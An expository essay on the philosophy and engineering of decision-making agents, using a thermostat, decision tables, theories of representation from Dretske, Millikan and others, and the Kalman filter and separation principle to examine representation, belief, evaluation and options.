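# What an agent needs in order to make decisions: representation, belief, evaluation and options

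## What making a decision involves

A thermostat is a switch that keeps a room close to a chosen temperature, its set point, by controlling a heater. In the simplest case, a thermostat set to 20°C turns the heater on when the room cools to 19, leaves it on until the room reaches 21, and then leaves it off until the room is back at 19. The gap between these limits keeps the heater from switching on and off every few seconds. It also means that a reading of 20 is not enough to tell whether the heater is running, because that depends on which limit the room reached last. Many older wall units use a strip of two metals, one of which shrinks faster than the other in the cold, so the strip bends as the room cools and closes an electrical contact.

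Decision theory is the study of how agents choose, or ought to choose, between courses of action, usually when the outcomes are uncertain. An agent is a system that represents its surroundings, ranks the states they could be in and acts accordingly. The standard examples are people and institutions, such as a commuter choosing a route or a government considering a vaccination programme. A thermostat also registers the temperature, works towards a target and acts, yet few people would say that it decides to heat the room. McCarthy (1979), in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines*, thought the thermostat a useful example because so simple a machine makes it clearer what we commit ourselves to when we ascribe beliefs to it.

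### Four capacities

The philosopher Bradley (2017), in *Rational Belief and Desire*, lists what an agent must be able to do to make decisions. It must represent different possible states of its environment and tell them apart. It must form beliefs about which state is the actual one, through perception or inference. It must compare the states by some standard of value and so judge some more desirable than others. To act on the world as well as think about it, the agent must also determine what its options are, evaluate them and exercise them.

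The four requirements are listed roughly in order of dependence. A system that cannot tell a cold room from a warm one cannot believe that the room is cold or prefer it warm. Belief and preference are more loosely connected, since someone can want a warm room without any idea of how warm it is now. Options come last because evaluating them draws on the other three.

Bradley then applies the list to a thermostat. The temperature reading is its representation of the room. When the reading is low enough, the thermostat is in a condition that amounts to the verdict "cold", a crude belief about which state is actual. Its values are that cold is bad and warm is good, and its options are to switch the heating on, switch it off or do nothing.

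Bradley's summary of the thermostat's values is slightly too crude, since a device that always preferred a warmer room would never switch the heating off. McCarthy ascribes to the thermostat the goal that the room should be "ok" and three possible beliefs (the room is too cold, too hot or OK). This fits its behaviour both when the room is too cold and when it is too hot. Bradley's version works if "warm" means "near the set point".

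### The decision table

Decision theorists usually set out a choice as a table. Bradley (2017), in *Decision Problems*, introduces the method with the example of someone on the way to an appointment. Walking means arriving a little late, whatever the traffic. Taking the bus means paying for a ticket, and the person will arrive early if traffic is light or very late if it is heavy, perhaps late enough to miss the appointment.

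Each row of the table is an option, something that the agent can do and can also refrain from doing. Each column is a state, a way the world might be that matters to how an action turns out. The states must exclude one another and must between them cover all the possibilities. Where a row meets a column stands the outcome, which is what results when the agent takes that option in that state. Each outcome has a utility, a number for how good it is by the agent's own standard. With some illustrative numbers, the table looks like this:

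| | Heavy traffic (probability 0.3) | Light traffic (probability 0.7) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the bus | Very late, ticket to pay: 0 | Early, ticket to pay: 10 | 7 |
| Walk | A little late, no ticket: 6 | A little late, no ticket: 6 | 6 |

An agent who knew the state of the traffic could ignore the other column and take whichever option had the better outcome. An agent who does not know must weigh the columns. The standard rule is to multiply the utility of each outcome by the probability of its state, add up the products along the row, and choose the option with the highest total. That total is the option's expected utility. For an option *a* with outcomes O₁ to Oₙ in the states S₁ to Sₙ,

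E(*a*) = P(S₁) × U(O₁) + … + P(Sₙ) × U(Oₙ).

The bus scores 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 10 = 7, and walking scores 6 in either state, so the agent should take the bus. The 7 is an average, and the actual trip will be worth either 0 or 10.

If *p* is the probability of heavy traffic, the bus scores 10 × (1 − *p*). At *p* = 0.4 the bus scores 6 and the options tie, and at any higher probability the agent should walk. A change in values can also change the choice. Suppose the agent would lose a job by missing the appointment, so the worst outcome is worth −20 instead of 0. With the probability of heavy traffic still at 0.3, the bus now scores 1 and walking is better. Bradley uses other figures (even odds, 3 and 0 for the bus, 1 for walking), so the bus scores higher, by 1.5 to 1.

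Every part of the table has to come from somewhere, and the capacities on Bradley's list are what supply it.

| Capacity | What it supplies in the bus example | The thermostat's candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Representation | The columns: heavy traffic, light traffic | The temperature reading |
| Belief | The probabilities, 0.3 and 0.7 | The verdict "cold" |
| Evaluation | The utilities, 0, 10 and 6 | "Warm is good" |
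| Options | The rows, the outcome in each cell, the comparison of 7 with 6, and getting on the bus | On, off or nothing |

The last line involves far more than the others. To fill in a cell, the agent has to judge what would happen if it took a given option in a given state. This is different from both knowing that the option exists and being able to carry it out.

Bradley's list also differs slightly from the table. The agent in the list ranks states, whereas the utilities in the table belong to outcomes. This matters little, because the same condition of the world can be either a state or an outcome. A full draft of Bradley's *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2015) gives the example of rain, which is a state for a farmer and an outcome for a shaman who knows some rain dances. Similarly, a warm room is a state that the thermostat detects and an outcome of running the heater.

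This does not imply that people always draw up such tables, or that they should. Bradley claims only that an agent who can frame a problem in this way, and who has probabilities and utilities for everything in it, should choose the option with the highest expected utility. If an agent cannot list the options, or does not know which features of the world their outcomes depend on, the agent has no table and the theory is inapplicable rather than false. Bradley thinks such cases are quite common.

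A decision that can be represented in a table can usually be represented in many different ones, and the best table depends partly on the agent's abilities. A table for deciding whether to carry an umbrella should include rain among its states, but not a dust storm on Mars. However, an agent that can't judge whether it will rain has little use for a column headed "rain". Extra columns also take time and effort to fill in, so a table that left nothing out would be useless to any real agent.

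The statistician Leonard Savage, whose work in the 1950s gave the table its standard form, imposed stricter conditions. The state must determine each option's outcome, the choice of option must not affect which state is actual or how probable it is, and an outcome must have the same value in every state. Everyday decisions can easily break these conditions. Someone deciding whether to buy health insurance might use "good health" and "poor health" as the states and sums of money as the outcomes. But money may be worth more to a sick person, who has to pay for help, and buying insurance may make illness more likely by leading people to take less care of their health.

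Bradley prefers the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's approach, which allows the probabilities of the states to differ between options and utility to depend on the state. The expected value of option *a* is then the sum of Pₐ(S) × U(*a*, S) over all the states, where Pₐ(S) is the probability of state S if the agent takes *a*. This handles the insurance case, but the agent now needs separate views about how likely illness would be with the policy and without it.

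### Crude judgements and missing ones

According to Bradley, the judgements on the list need not be refined, detailed or even conscious, so cognitively primitive entities may well have most or all of the capacities. Someone who catches the bus every morning has probably never put a number on heavy traffic, but a rough sense that the road is usually clear can take the place of the table's 0.7. On this account, even a thermostat has a view of the room and a set of values, though the view is all-or-nothing and the values can be stated in six words.

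Bradley's other claim about the thermostat is in tension with this one. If asked why the thermostat switched the heating on, we might answer that the room was cold and the heating would warm it. If a person had switched it on, this answer would normally give both their reason and the cause of their action. Bradley argues that the reason we give for the thermostat is not the cause of the switching, because the thermostat makes no judgement about what would happen if it took one action or another.

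Cold causes the thermostat's metal strip to bend, so part of the reason for turning on the heating, that the room is cold, has a counterpart in the mechanism. But nothing in the mechanism corresponds to the rest of the reason, that heating will warm the room. Bradley writes that the thermostat's actions are chosen "implicitly in view of the consequences", but the person who connected it to a heater seems to be the one who had the consequences in view. If that person had connected it to an air conditioner by mistake, it would turn on the cooling in a cold room and keep it on. In terms of the table, the thermostat has a fixed response for each column and nothing in the cells.

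The two claims are compatible because making a crude judgement is different from making none. A critic could reply that Bradley is applying a double standard, since if the wiring can implicitly hold the value "warm is good", it can also implicitly hold "heating warms the room". The best answer is probably that the value has its own part of the device, the dial. Turning the dial changes what the thermostat works towards and leaves the rest of the device as it was, but no dial sets what the thermostat takes heating to do.

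The draft of the book calls agents that make this kind of judgement "prospectively rational", meaning that they represent and evaluate both the current state of their environment and the states that might or would come about if they intervened in it.

### Other lists of conditions

In their 2011 book *Group Agency*, Christian List and Philip Pettit wanted an account of agency that would cover companies, courts and governments as well as people. According to Pauer-Studer's *A Constitutive Account Of Group Agency* (2016), they count something as an agent if it meets three conditions, and not otherwise. It needs states that represent the world, such as beliefs, and states that motivate it, such as desires or preferences. It must also be able to process both kinds of state and act on them. List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021) gives the example of a person who believes there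 is tea in the kitchen, wants tea, and goes there to get some.

These conditions combine Bradley's representation and belief and recast evaluation as motivation. The larger difference is that they require only that the agent act in a way that fits its beliefs and goals, not that it survey its options or work out where each would lead. List and Pettit accept that a robot can meet them, and the wording does not seem to exclude a thermostat. Pauer-Studer objects that such conditions describe the mechanics of agency and omit the agent's reflection on whether it has a reason to act on a desire, which is a much more demanding requirement than any on Bradley's list. On this view, the robot's program explains how the robot moves but does not make it an agent in the full sense.

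In *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon*, Adlam, McQueen and Waegell (2025) also require more than List and Pettit do, but they add foresight. They ask whether a system that obeys quantum mechanics throughout, with no classical parts, could be an agent. They say an agent must be able to build a world model, meaning stored information from which it can work out which states follow from which actions. It must use that model to judge what each available action would probably lead to, and it must be able to reliably perform the action with the highest expected utility.

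Adlam and colleagues use another choice between walking and the bus as their example. Rain has a probability of 0.8, getting wet is worth −10 and the exercise is worth 5, so walking scores 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 5 = −3. To compare the options, the agent copies its world model for each one and models itself taking that option in the copy. Quantum mechanics forbids copying unknown quantum states, which is one reason Adlam and colleagues conclude that a purely quantum agent is impossible.

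Adlam and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers use the word "agent" more broadly. They cite Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook, which classifies a thermostat as a "simple reflex agent", one that acts on its current reading by a fixed rule. Adlam and colleagues don't count such devices as agents, because following a fixed rule doesn't involve comparing what different actions would lead to. Bradley also finds that a thermostat makes no such comparison, but is still willing to speak of the way it makes decisions, though with some reluctance about the phrase.

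## Representation: telling possible states of the world apart

A representation is an internal condition that stands for a state of the world and can be wrong about it. On Bradley's account, a thermostat's temperature reading is a representation. Whether it counts as one depends on what "standing for" requires. Proposed standards range from mere correlation to the kind of perception that lets a person see white paper as white in the shade.

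### Covariation

The weakest standard is covariation, which means that one thing varies reliably with another. The thermostat's metal strip bends further as the room cools, so someone who could see only the strip could work out the temperature. The philosopher Fred Dretske built a theory of information on relations like this, in which one event carries information about another only if a lawful regularity connects them (*Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, 1983). A ringing telephone carries the information that someone has dialled its number. If a second telephone always happens to ring at the same time, neither carries information about the other's callers, because the match is a coincidence.

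Dretske's definition is strict. A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is F when

P(*s* is F | *r*, *k*) = 1 and P(*s* is F | *k*) < 1,

where *k* is whatever the receiver already knows about the possibilities. The second condition rules out signals that tell the receiver nothing new.

One reason for requiring a probability of exactly 1 is that information has to be preserved along a chain of causes, such as the thermostat's chain from the air to the strip to the electrical contact. If a probability of 0.9 were enough and two successive links each achieved 0.91, each link would pass on its information, but the probability across both could fall to about 0.83, which is below the threshold. Dretske also thinks that a lower threshold would allow someone to have the information that something is true without knowing it. Someone who draws a ball unseen from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white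 ones does not know that it is red, even though the probability that it is red is 0.94.

It follows that information cannot be false. If the room is warm, nothing carries the information that it is cold. But Ludwig (1993) points out in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior* that whatever represents can also misrepresent, so covariation alone is not representation. Covariation is also far too common to be sufficient for representation. Tree rings covary with growth and puddles freeze in the cold, but a frozen puddle does not represent the weather.

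### Function and error

Dretske's remedy, in *Aspects of Cognitive Representation* (1984), was to define a representational system as one whose function is to indicate, by its various states, how things stand with something else. A car's tachometer and a doorbell both qualify. A device keeps its function even when it fails to perform it, which makes error possible. Feser (2010) gives the example of a faulty doorbell that rings by itself. We still take the ringing to mean that someone has pressed the button, because the bell's function is to indicate that. In a 1988 passage quoted in Egan's *How to Think about Mental Content*, Dretske argues that only a system able to get things wrong has "something approximating meaning" when it gets them right.

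A candle can make a thermostat keep a room too cold. Suppose the thermostat is set to 20°C, the room is at 20, and someone holds a lit candle under the thermostat, keeping the air around its sensing strip 5 degrees warmer than the rest of the room. The strip warms to 25 and the heater stays off. The room and the strip then cool together until the strip reaches 19 and the room 14. The heater comes on and runs until the strip is at 21 and the room at 16. From then on the strip moves between 19 and 21, as it did before, while the room moves between 14 and 16.

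Every part of the thermostat is working properly. The reading is right about the air at the sensor and wrong about the room, so whether it is an error depends on which of these it is supposed to indicate. The physics of the strip doesn't determine this. If anything, it points to the air at the sensor, which the strip follows with or without a candle. But people install thermostats to control room temperature, and this gives the strip the function of indicating that temperature. If someone had installed the same strip to protect equipment from overheating, the candle would cause no error, because the strip's function would be to indicate the heat at the sensor.

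Dretske distinguishes what a representation is about from how it represents that thing. When someone mistakes a bush for a crouching animal and runs away, their perception is of the bush but represents it as an animal. The thermostat's reading is about the room and, with the candle there, represents it as warm enough. Dretske also asks which features of a representation affect what a control system does. A picture hung over a hole in the wall hides the hole equally well whatever it shows. In the thermostat, by contrast, the amount the strip bends both indicates the temperature and works the switch.

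### Where the function comes from

The thermostat gets its function from the people who designed and installed it. If all functions came from people, animals would have no representations of their own. Dretske and others therefore look to natural selection and learning as sources of function. Theories that appeal to selection usually take a thing's function to be what it was selected for, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* explains. L'Hôte (2009) considers the ability to explain misrepresentation the main advantage of such theories.

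Dretske's example, which Feser also describes, is a marine bacterium that moves along the earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere these bacteria swim towards magnetic north, which takes them downwards because the field there slopes into the earth. They thrive only without oxygen, so the mechanism may have the function of keeping them away from oxygen-rich surface water. A bar magnet in the right position would make them swim up instead. This is like the candle case, except that there is no designer to consult. The bacterium's internal magnet would still represent the direction of the field around it correctly, but it would misrepresent the way to safe water. Selection favoured the bacterium's ancestors because following the field normally led them to safe water.

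*Building Belief* (Stich, 1990) describes how, on Dretske's account, a rat learns that pressing a bar produces food when a light is on. The rat already has an internal state that indicates the light, and training makes this state a cause of pressing the bar. The state acquires this role because it indicates the light, so indicating the light becomes its function.

Stich asks why the function of the rat's internal state should be to indicate the light. The switch that turns on the light also connects the bar to the food dispenser, so the state also indicates that the switch is closed, that the experimenter is in the lab and that pressing the bar will now produce food. Stich can rule out some candidates, such as the state of the city's power supply, but sees no way to choose among the rest. If the rat's state represents the light, it helps the rat tell the columns of a decision table apart.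 If it represents that pressing will bring food, it also fills in a cell, and the rat makes the kind of judgement that Bradley says a thermostat lacks.

Stich also thinks that indication itself can be indeterminate. Birds that have eaten a foul-tasting monarch butterfly learn to avoid both monarchs and the similar-looking viceroys. (Stich takes viceroys to be harmless. Biologists later found that they taste bad too, but the argument works with any harmless mimic.) The bird's internal state indicates monarchs where there are no viceroys, but only "monarch or viceroy" where both are common. If viceroys gradually become rarer across a region, there is no point at which the state stops indicating "monarch or viceroy" and starts indicating monarchs. A bird in the middle that avoids a rare viceroy may be mistaking it for a monarch or correctly classing it as "monarch or viceroy", and Stich sees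 no principled way to decide.

Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, concludes that Dretske's attempt to combine correlation with function fails, but in a way that points towards a better theory. One possible fix is to drop the requirement of correlation. Bechtel, in *Representations and Cognitive Explanations*, adopts Ruth Millikan's example of an instrument for detecting radiation leaks. Even if no leak ever occurred, its false alarms would still represent leaks. Bechtel concludes that representation depends on how another process uses the state, and so involves what is represented, the representation and its user. In the thermostat, these are the room's temperature, the strip and the switch.

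Any account on which function depends on history faces a further objection. If a landslide happened to assemble a strip, a switch and a heater in the right arrangement, the result would regulate temperature as well as any thermostat, but on such an account it would represent nothing. This may be acceptable for a thermostat but is harder to accept for a person. Ludwig argues that even if we were convinced that someone had existed for only five minutes, we would still explain their behaviour by their reasons, which Dretske's appeal to learning does not allow. The objection is weaker against accounts that base function on what a state now does for the system.

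### Constancy and multiple cues

In *Origins of Objectivity* (2010), the philosopher Tyler Burge argues that standards like Dretske's are too low. If "represents" means only that a state covaries with something and has the function of doing so, the word adds nothing to an explanation that already mentions the covariation and the function. Burge thinks perceptual representation requires perceptual constancy, the capacity to track a property as the same even when the stimulation it produces changes. White paper in the shade can send less light to the eye than coal in bright sunshine, yet people see the paper as white and the coal as black. To do this, the visual system must separate the effect of the surface from that of the lighting.

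An ordinary thermostat lacks constancy for room temperature. Its bimetallic strip bends by the same amount at 20 degrees whether the room is at 20 or the room is at 15 and a candle is heating the strip. A device with constancy would respond differently in these two cases, and would respond to a room at 15 in the same way with or without the candle. To do this, it would need more information than the strip's own temperature.

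Kim Sterelny makes a different demand in *Thought in a Hostile World* (2003), which distinguishes systems that detect a feature of the environment by a single cue from those that track it by several. A single cue can fail. Some ants recognise a dead nestmate mainly by oleic acid, which forms as the body decays, and in 1958 Edward O. Wilson and colleagues reported that ants would carry a live nestmate daubed with the acid to the refuse pile. Sterelny thinks that tracking by several cues is especially valuable to animals whose predators, prey or rivals benefit from misleading them.

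The thermostat relies on one cue, so it also fails Sterelny's demand. With sensors on three walls, it could ignore any reading far from the other two, and a single candle would no longer cause an error. Three candles, one by each sensor, still would, because the sensors all rely on the same kind of cue. Burge's demand would probably be harder to meet, because comparing readings doesn't separate the room's effect on each reading from the flame's.

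### The Watt governor

Some critics doubt that we should speak of representation even by the lower standards. In the 1995 paper *What Might Cognition Be, If Not Computation?*, the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that a device can regulate something very well without representing it. His example was the governor that James Watt used to keep a steam engine at a constant speed.

The engine turns a flywheel, which turns an upright spindle. Two hinged arms hang from the spindle, each with a metal ball at the end. The faster the spindle turns, the higher the balls swing. A linkage connects the arms to the steam valve. When the engine speeds up, the arms rise and partly close the valve, so less steam gets through and the engine slows down. When the engine runs too slowly, the arms fall and the valve opens again.

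Van Gelder describes the movement of the arms with the equation

d²θ/dt² = (*n*ω)² cos θ sin θ − (*g*/*l*) sin θ − *r* dθ/dt,

where θ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, ω is the speed of the engine, *n* is the gearing between engine and spindle, *g* is gravity, *l* is the length of the arms and *r* is a constant for friction. The three terms are the outward effect of the rotation, the pull of gravity and the friction at the hinges. When the raised arms are steady, both rates of change are zero, so cos θ = *g*/(*l*(*n*ω)²), and each engine speed has its own angle. If the arms are half a metre long, for example, they settle at about 44° when the spindle turns 50 times a minute and at about 60° when it turns 60 times.

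An engineer could do the same job with a computer that measured the speed, compared it with the desired speed, measured the steam pressure, calculated the necessary change, adjusted the valve and started again. That computer would contain numbers standing for the speed and the pressure. Van Gelder thinks it is misleading to say that the arm angle likewise stands for the speed of Watt's engine. Standard explanations of the governor never mention representation. A correlation between angle and speed would not be enough for representation, and the two correlate properly only when the engine is running steadily, because the arms take time to catch up when the speed changes. Van Gelder's main argument is that the angle and the speed continuously determine each other, a relationship too complex to describe as one thing standing for another.

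Bechtel replies that the arm angle does represent engine speed, and treats the delay as misrepresentation, which any account of representation must allow. This seems right, since a thermometer also takes time to adjust when someone carries it into a warmer room. Bechtel also sees no reason why a thing can't represent something it helps to change. The thermostat's strip represents the room's temperature and also helps to change it, because its bending turns on the heater.

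The argument about explanation is harder to answer. Bechtel replies that explanations of the governor rely on the idea of representation even when they don't use the word. The speed of the flywheel can't move the valve directly, so Watt added the arms to turn speed into an angle that the linkage could use. To understand the governor, someone would first need to learn that the arms register the speed. The possibility of error also supports Bechtel. If a hinge rusts while the arms are low, the valve stays open however fast the engine runs, and it is natural to say the arms are showing the wrong speed.

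A drawback of Bechtel's view is that it counts very simple things as representations. The float in a toilet cistern, for example, would represent the water level for the refill valve. Tonneau suggests that van Gelder and Bechtel probably disagree because they have different conceptions of representation. Bechtel accepts that the governor's representation is very low-level, and suggests that van Gelder may really be objecting to higher-level representations, such as concepts and linguistic symbols.

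### Robots that use the world as their own model

Around the same time, the roboticist Rodney Brooks was building robots that kept no central model of their surroundings. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990), Brooks wrote that "the world is its own best model", and that a robot should sense it often enough not to need a stored description. One of the robots, Herbert, collected drinks cans from offices, taking each step in response to what it sensed. When it found a can, its steering system lined it up with the can but sent no message to the arm. The arm started to move when it registered that the wheels had stopped, and the hand closed when something interrupted an infrared beam between its fingers.

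In his 1991 paper *Intelligence without Representation*, quoted in *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*, Brooks writes of a robot like Herbert that "There are no choices to be made", because its action depends largely on the state of the world. So even if Herbert shows that useful behaviour needs very little representation, it doesn't show that making decisions needs very little.

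Brooks's position was also less extreme than the title suggests. Later in 1991, Brooks told critics they had misread the paper if they thought the robots could have no representations at all. The robots could have partial models of the world, but not explicit representations of goals or the elaborate descriptions that AI researchers traditionally used.

### States that are possible but not actual

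The robot Herbert could rely on the world because the cans it collected were there to be sensed. The philosopher Andy Clark expects internal models to matter more as tasks involve more of "the distal, abstract and non-existent". Clark and Josefa Toribio call such tasks "representation-hungry", and Bechtel gives long-range planning and decision making as examples. Bechtel leaves open whether such planning and decision making need higher-level representations, and warns that many tasks thought to need them may not.

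Deciding under uncertainty seems to require representing states that may not be actual. Someone choosing between walking and taking the bus has to consider both heavy and light traffic, although at most one of them is actual. A thermostat's metal strip distinguishes a cold room from a warm one by taking a different position at each temperature. Because it can only be in one position at a time, it cannot represent a warm room while the room is cold, except by mistake.

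The candle causes this mistake. When the room is at 15 degrees and the strip is at 20, the thermostat represents a state that is not actual as if it were actual, and controls the heater accordingly. But a commuter can consider the possibility of heavy traffic without concluding that the road is blocked. Dretske's theory of information doesn't capture this difference. Throwing a die generates about 2.6 bits of information (log₂ 6) because it reduces six possibilities to one, but neither the die nor a gauge that registers the result needs to represent the other five.

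The thermostat does retain a trace of something absent, because between its two limits the position of the switch shows which one the strip reached last. But this trace serves only to keep the heater in its present condition. Sterelny calls a representation "decoupled" if it isn't tied to a particular response and can guide many different actions. A commuter needs something like this to think about heavy traffic. If representing heavy traffic always made the commuter walk, the commuter could not compare walking with taking the bus.

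## Belief: settling which state is the actual one

A commuter who can consider both heavy and light traffic still needs a belief about which one is actual. The belief can be all-or-nothing, like the thermostat's reading of "cold", or a probability, like those in the decision table.

### From a reading to an estimate

The thermostat determines which state is actual by comparing a reading with a threshold. It responds the same way to a reading of 18.9 as to a reading of 5, and it doesn't distinguish a damaged sensor from a good one. When a new reading arrives, the only trace of the last one is the position of the switch.

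A more elaborate controller could treat each reading as evidence and combine it with its existing estimate. Suppose that estimate, called the prior, is 20 degrees with a variance of 4. Variance is the average squared distance from the estimate, so a variance of 4 means the room is typically within about 2 degrees of 20. The sensor then reads 17, and its errors have a variance of 1.

The standard method for combining the two is the Kalman filter. Stanford's *Linear Quadratic Stochastic Control with Partial State Observation* (2009), a lecture for engineers, gives the general formulas. For a single temperature they reduce to three lines:

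gain = 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8

new estimate = 20 + 0.8 × (17 − 20) = 17.6

new variance = (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8.

The gain is the prior's share of the total variance, and it determines how far the estimate moves towards the reading. Here the estimate moves most of the way, because the sensor is more reliable than the prior. The new variance is lower than either the prior's or the sensor's, because the two together are better evidence than either alone.

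If the errors follow the bell-shaped Gaussian curve, the estimate also gives the probabilities used in a decision table. The probability that the room is below 19 degrees was 0.31 before the reading and is 0.94 after it. With a worse sensor, whose errors have a variance of 16, the gain would be only 0.2. The same reading of 17 would give an estimate of 19.4 with a variance of 3.2, and the probability that the room is below 19 would be 0.41. The thermostat would turn on the heater in both cases.

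The controller can also use its current estimate to forecast the next temperature. Suppose the room loses half a degree every ten minutes with the heater off, and unpredictable draughts add 0.2 to the variance. The forecast for ten minutes later is 17.1 degrees with a variance of 1.0, and this becomes the next prior. If the sensor then reads 18, the new estimate is 17.55 with a variance of 0.5. If the sensor fails, the controller still has the forecast, although it becomes less certain every ten minutes. The forecast depends on knowing what the heater does to the room, so even this kind of belief uses a model of what actions cause.

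A candle under the sensor would still mislead this controller. The Kalman filter assumes that the sensor's errors average out to zero, but the candle always adds 5 degrees, so the estimate would drift towards the false readings. Unlike the thermostat, though, this controller has a forecast to compare its readings with, which makes the problem detectable. If the room is at 17.1 as predicted and the candle raises the reading to 22.1, the gap of 5 degrees is about three and a half times its expected size. A designer could have the controller ignore readings that far from the forecast.

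### States that describe and direct at once

An estimate of 17.6 degrees doesn't determine what the heater should do. But in the thermostat, a single event, the closing of an electrical contact, both registers "cold" and signals the heater to turn on. This raises the question of whether a belief has to be separate from the push to act.

Millikan (1995), in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, starts from Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a grocery list, which can be either a shopping list or an inventory of what someone has bought. If the list doesn't match the contents of the bag, the mistake is in the bag when the list is a shopping list and in the list when it is an inventory. Millikan calls the first use directive, as desires are, and the second descriptive, as beliefs are.

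Some representations are both descriptive and directive. When a hen finds food, she gives a call that brings her chicks to the spot. The call is descriptive because it works properly only if there is food there, and directive because its function is to make the chicks come and eat. Millikan assumes that the call leads straight to action, without the chicks first forming a belief that there is food, consulting a desire to eat, and inferring that they should go. Millikan names such representations "pushmi-pullyu", after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories.

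Millikan thinks the hen's call is more primitive than a belief or a desire, and not a combination of the two. A pure description of the facts and a pure goal are each useless without the other, so an animal can use them only if it can already combine them through inference, an ability the chicks don't need in order to use the call.

The thermostat's verdict fits this description well. When the room is at 18 degrees, the verdict is "cold" if the dial is set to 20 and "warm" if it is set to 16. So "cold" means that the room is colder than someone wants, and it also starts the heater. Bradley's list assigns belief and evaluation to different capacities, but the thermostat's verdict combines them.

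Storing information in a map does not necessarily separate it from action. Millikan discusses evidence that a honeybee has an internal map of its surroundings, and that another bee's dance leads it to mark the location of nectar on that map. If the bee only ever uses the mark to fly to the nectar, the mark is still pushmi-pullyu. That would change if the bee also used the mark to find its way home or avoid a rival colony.

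Millikan suspects that people have pushmi-pullyu states too. An intention to go to Leeds on Friday guides a person's travel arrangements and also represents where they will be, so they don't agree to meet a friend in London that day. Storing a separate prediction with the same content would add little. If Millikan is right, the capacity for separate beliefs and desires doesn't replace the older kind of state, and a person's decisions may involve both.

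### Beliefs that serve more than one purpose

Sterelny's decoupled representations are the opposite of pushmi-pullyu states. *The Natural History of Desire* (Spurrett, 2015) explains how Sterelny thinks decoupled representations could have evolved. His account starts with a detection system, which links one cue to one response. For example, a cockroach runs when hairs on its body detect a gust of air. Such a system takes few resources and works well in what Sterelny calls a transparent environment, where the cue reliably accompanies whatever matters to the animal.

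Cuckoos lay eggs in reed warblers' nests, so a warbler needs several cues to decide whether to reject an egg. It responds to the egg's size, colour and shape, when it appeared, and whether a cuckoo has recently been near the nest. Using that last cue requires carrying information forward in time, as the Kalman filter does. Combining cues and carrying information forward improve only the input to the response, but decoupling also requires a choice of outputs, which Sterelny calls response breadth. For example, a vervet monkey that recognises a martial eagle may hide, prepare to fight or simply become more alert.

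Papineau (2004), in *Friendly Thoughts on the Evolution of Cognition*, doubts that response breadth is the right test for decoupling. The monkey might have separate representations for "eagle close by", "eagle in the middle distance" and "eagle far away", each tied to a single response. Sterelny answers that the representation of an eagle as such would still be decoupled. Papineau accepts this but prefers a test that finer perception can't undermine, on which a representation is decoupled if it leads to different actions when the animal has different motivations. For example, an animal that sees a fruit tree may climb it when hungry and shelter under it when hot.

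The thermostat passes a literal reading of Papineau's test if the dial counts as its motivation, because the same bend in the metal strip turns the heater on at one setting and leaves it off at another. But Papineau also describes belief-like states as available for many different purposes, and the strip serves only one, keeping the room near a chosen temperature. The more elaborate controller's estimate would fit this description better if the building also used it to control the vents and to warn the owner about frozen pipes.

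Not every animal that sees a tree passes the test either. Papineau points out that a frog uses different visual information for catching prey, avoiding obstacles and jumping away from threats, and that damage to its visual system can remove one of these abilities and spare the others. An animal might likewise seek a tree's shade because it sees shadow and climb the tree because it sees fruit, without using a single representation of the tree for both actions. Papineau still expects decoupling to be more widespread than Sterelny does. Sterelny conjectures that it may have appeared only when great apes began to keep track of one another's mental states.

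### An optimal controller in two parts

An engineer designing a heating controller for a room with an unreliable sensor could look for the best rule for turning the whole history of readings into a heater setting. It would be easier to divide the controller into two parts, one that estimates the temperature and another that uses the estimate to decide how much to heat. Under the separation principle, there is a class of problems for which the best two-part design performs as well as the best single rule.

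In the standard version, the system is linear, meaning that the next state is a weighted sum of the present state and the control, plus noise:

xₜ₊₁ = A xₜ + B uₜ + wₜ,  yₜ = C xₜ + vₜ.

Here x is the state, u is the control, y is the sensor reading, and w and v are Gaussian noise. The cost is quadratic, so an error twice as large costs four times as much. The optimal control is then

uₜ = Kₜ x̂ₜ,

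where x̂ₜ is the Kalman filter's estimate and Kₜ is the rule that would be optimal if the controller knew the state exactly. In other words, the controller should make the best estimate it can and then act as if the estimate were the truth.

A single step shows why the uncertainty makes no difference to the action. Let x be the distance of the room from its set point of 20 degrees, and suppose the controller can change the temperature once, by *u* degrees. The cost is the squared distance from the set point afterwards, plus *u*² for fuel. The expected cost is

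(x̂ + *u*)² + Σ + *u*²,

where Σ is the variance of the estimate. The variance makes the expected cost higher, but no choice of *u* can change it, so the best choice depends only on x̂ and is −x̂/2. With an estimate of 17.6 degrees, x̂ is −2.4 and the controller should warm the room by 1.2 degrees. It should do the same if the variance is 8 instead of 0.8.

With many steps, an action might also affect how much the controller learns later. In the linear case, according to lecture notes from Polytechnique Montréal, the controller has no influence on the quality of the estimate. Heating shifts the temperature by an amount the estimator can allow for, and it doesn't change the sensor's noise. According to the Stanford lecture, the filter's gain doesn't depend on the costs, and the control rule doesn't depend on the noise. One engineer could therefore design the estimator without knowing the desired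 temperature, while another designed the control rule without knowing how noisy the sensor is.

*The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux* (2011) describes mistakes in early treatments of this result. The mistakes came from overlooking that a nonlinear control rule can make the state non-Gaussian even when the noise is Gaussian. According to *Mean Field approach to stochastic control with partial information* (2019), the principle depends on linearity and quadratic costs, while Gaussian noise mainly makes the estimate easier to compute.

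Without those two conditions, acting on the best single estimate can be a mistake. The commuter who would lose their job by being very late should walk, but would take the bus if they treated light traffic, the more likely state, as certain. *Sensor Management in Multi-Stage Stochastic Control Problems with Imperfect State Information* (2025) explains that a more general form of separation still holds. The first part of the controller calculates the probability of every state given all the information so far, and the second uses those probabilities to choose an action. The belief is then the whole distribution, like the row of probabilities in a decision table.

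### Optimal control without a separate estimate

The separation principle implies that an optimal controller can have two parts, but not that every optimal controller does. A controller that looked up the right action for each history of readings in an enormous table would behave identically.

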